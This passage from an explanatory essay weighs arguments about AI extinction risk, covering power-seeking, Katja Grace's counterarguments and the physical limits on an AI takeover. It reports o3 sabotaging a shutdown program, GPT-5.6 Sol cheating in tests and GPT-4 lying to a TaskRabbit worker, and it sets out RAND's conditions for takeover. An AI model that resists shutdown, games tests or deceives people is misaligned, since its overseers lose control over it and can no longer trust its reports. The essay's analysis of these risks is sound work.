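However, developers don't choose goals at random. They can train a system to accept shutdown, and LeCun replied to Russell that only an incompetent engineer would build a robot whose objectives nobody could correct. Turner himself has warned against treating the theorem as a prediction about trained models. The theorem shows that power is useful for most goals, but a system might not plan far enough ahead to seek it.

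Experiments partly support both sides. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to switch it off, so that it could finish a set of mathematics problems. Nobody had given o3 an instinct for survival, and in some runs it resisted even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Two Google DeepMind researchers then found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. LeCun is therefore right that engineers can correct this sort of behaviour, at least in simple cases.

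### Grace's counterarguments

Some of the best objections come from Katja Grace, who takes the danger seriously. She leads AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers. In October 2022 she published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, and two months later she wrote an essay in favour of slowing AI down.

Grace points out that "goal-directed" is vague. A useful agent needs to pursue aims in some sense, but that doesn't mean it will pursue a single aim in every situation, whatever the consequences. This is a good objection to scenarios that involve a perfect maximiser. It applies less to a cruder agent that causes damage while finishing a task, though such an agent would be easier to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, required no goal beyond the test.

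She also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Image generators learn to draw convincing human faces without being given a list of what a face requires, and perhaps AI could learn human values equally well. The reply is that a system can know what people want without acting on it. For example, language models can explain why cheating is wrong, but GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated in METR's tests.

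Grace also argues that humans owe their success to cooperation and to the knowledge and tools they inherit from earlier generations, rather than to individual brains. An AI that was cleverer than any one person would still face billions of people with tools, including other AI systems. That gives people a real advantage, but AI agents can also cooperate and use tools, and they start with much of humanity's written knowledge.

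One of her objections is that the same argument would apply to large corporations. They pursue goals that don't quite match everyone else's, and together their employees can do far more than any individual can, so by this reasoning they should already have destroyed the world. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, as Coxon did. A company that replaced most of its staff with copies of one model would lose much of that protection. Another answer is that corporations need living customers and workers, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might not.

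### Hands and power stations

Software needs people or machines to act in the physical world. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, gained access to important physical systems, persuaded or deceived people into helping, and could keep running without human maintenance. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working.

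AI can get some physical help from people. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, with some help from researchers. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Getting thousands of people to build a weapon without anyone becoming suspicious would be much harder than this, but the people involved might not know what they were working on.

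A pathogen would need less equipment than a war because it spreads by itself. But making one takes laboratory skills, which AI did not clearly give beginners in the February 2026 trial. The need for maintenance also does not protect against a permanent dictatorship, because its rulers would keep people alive to run the power stations.

Physical limits are therefore a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine kills everyone soon after it becomes self-aware. These limits delay the danger, but companies are already developing robots and connecting AI to factories and power grids for ordinary commercial reasons, and each success makes AI less dependent on people for physical work.
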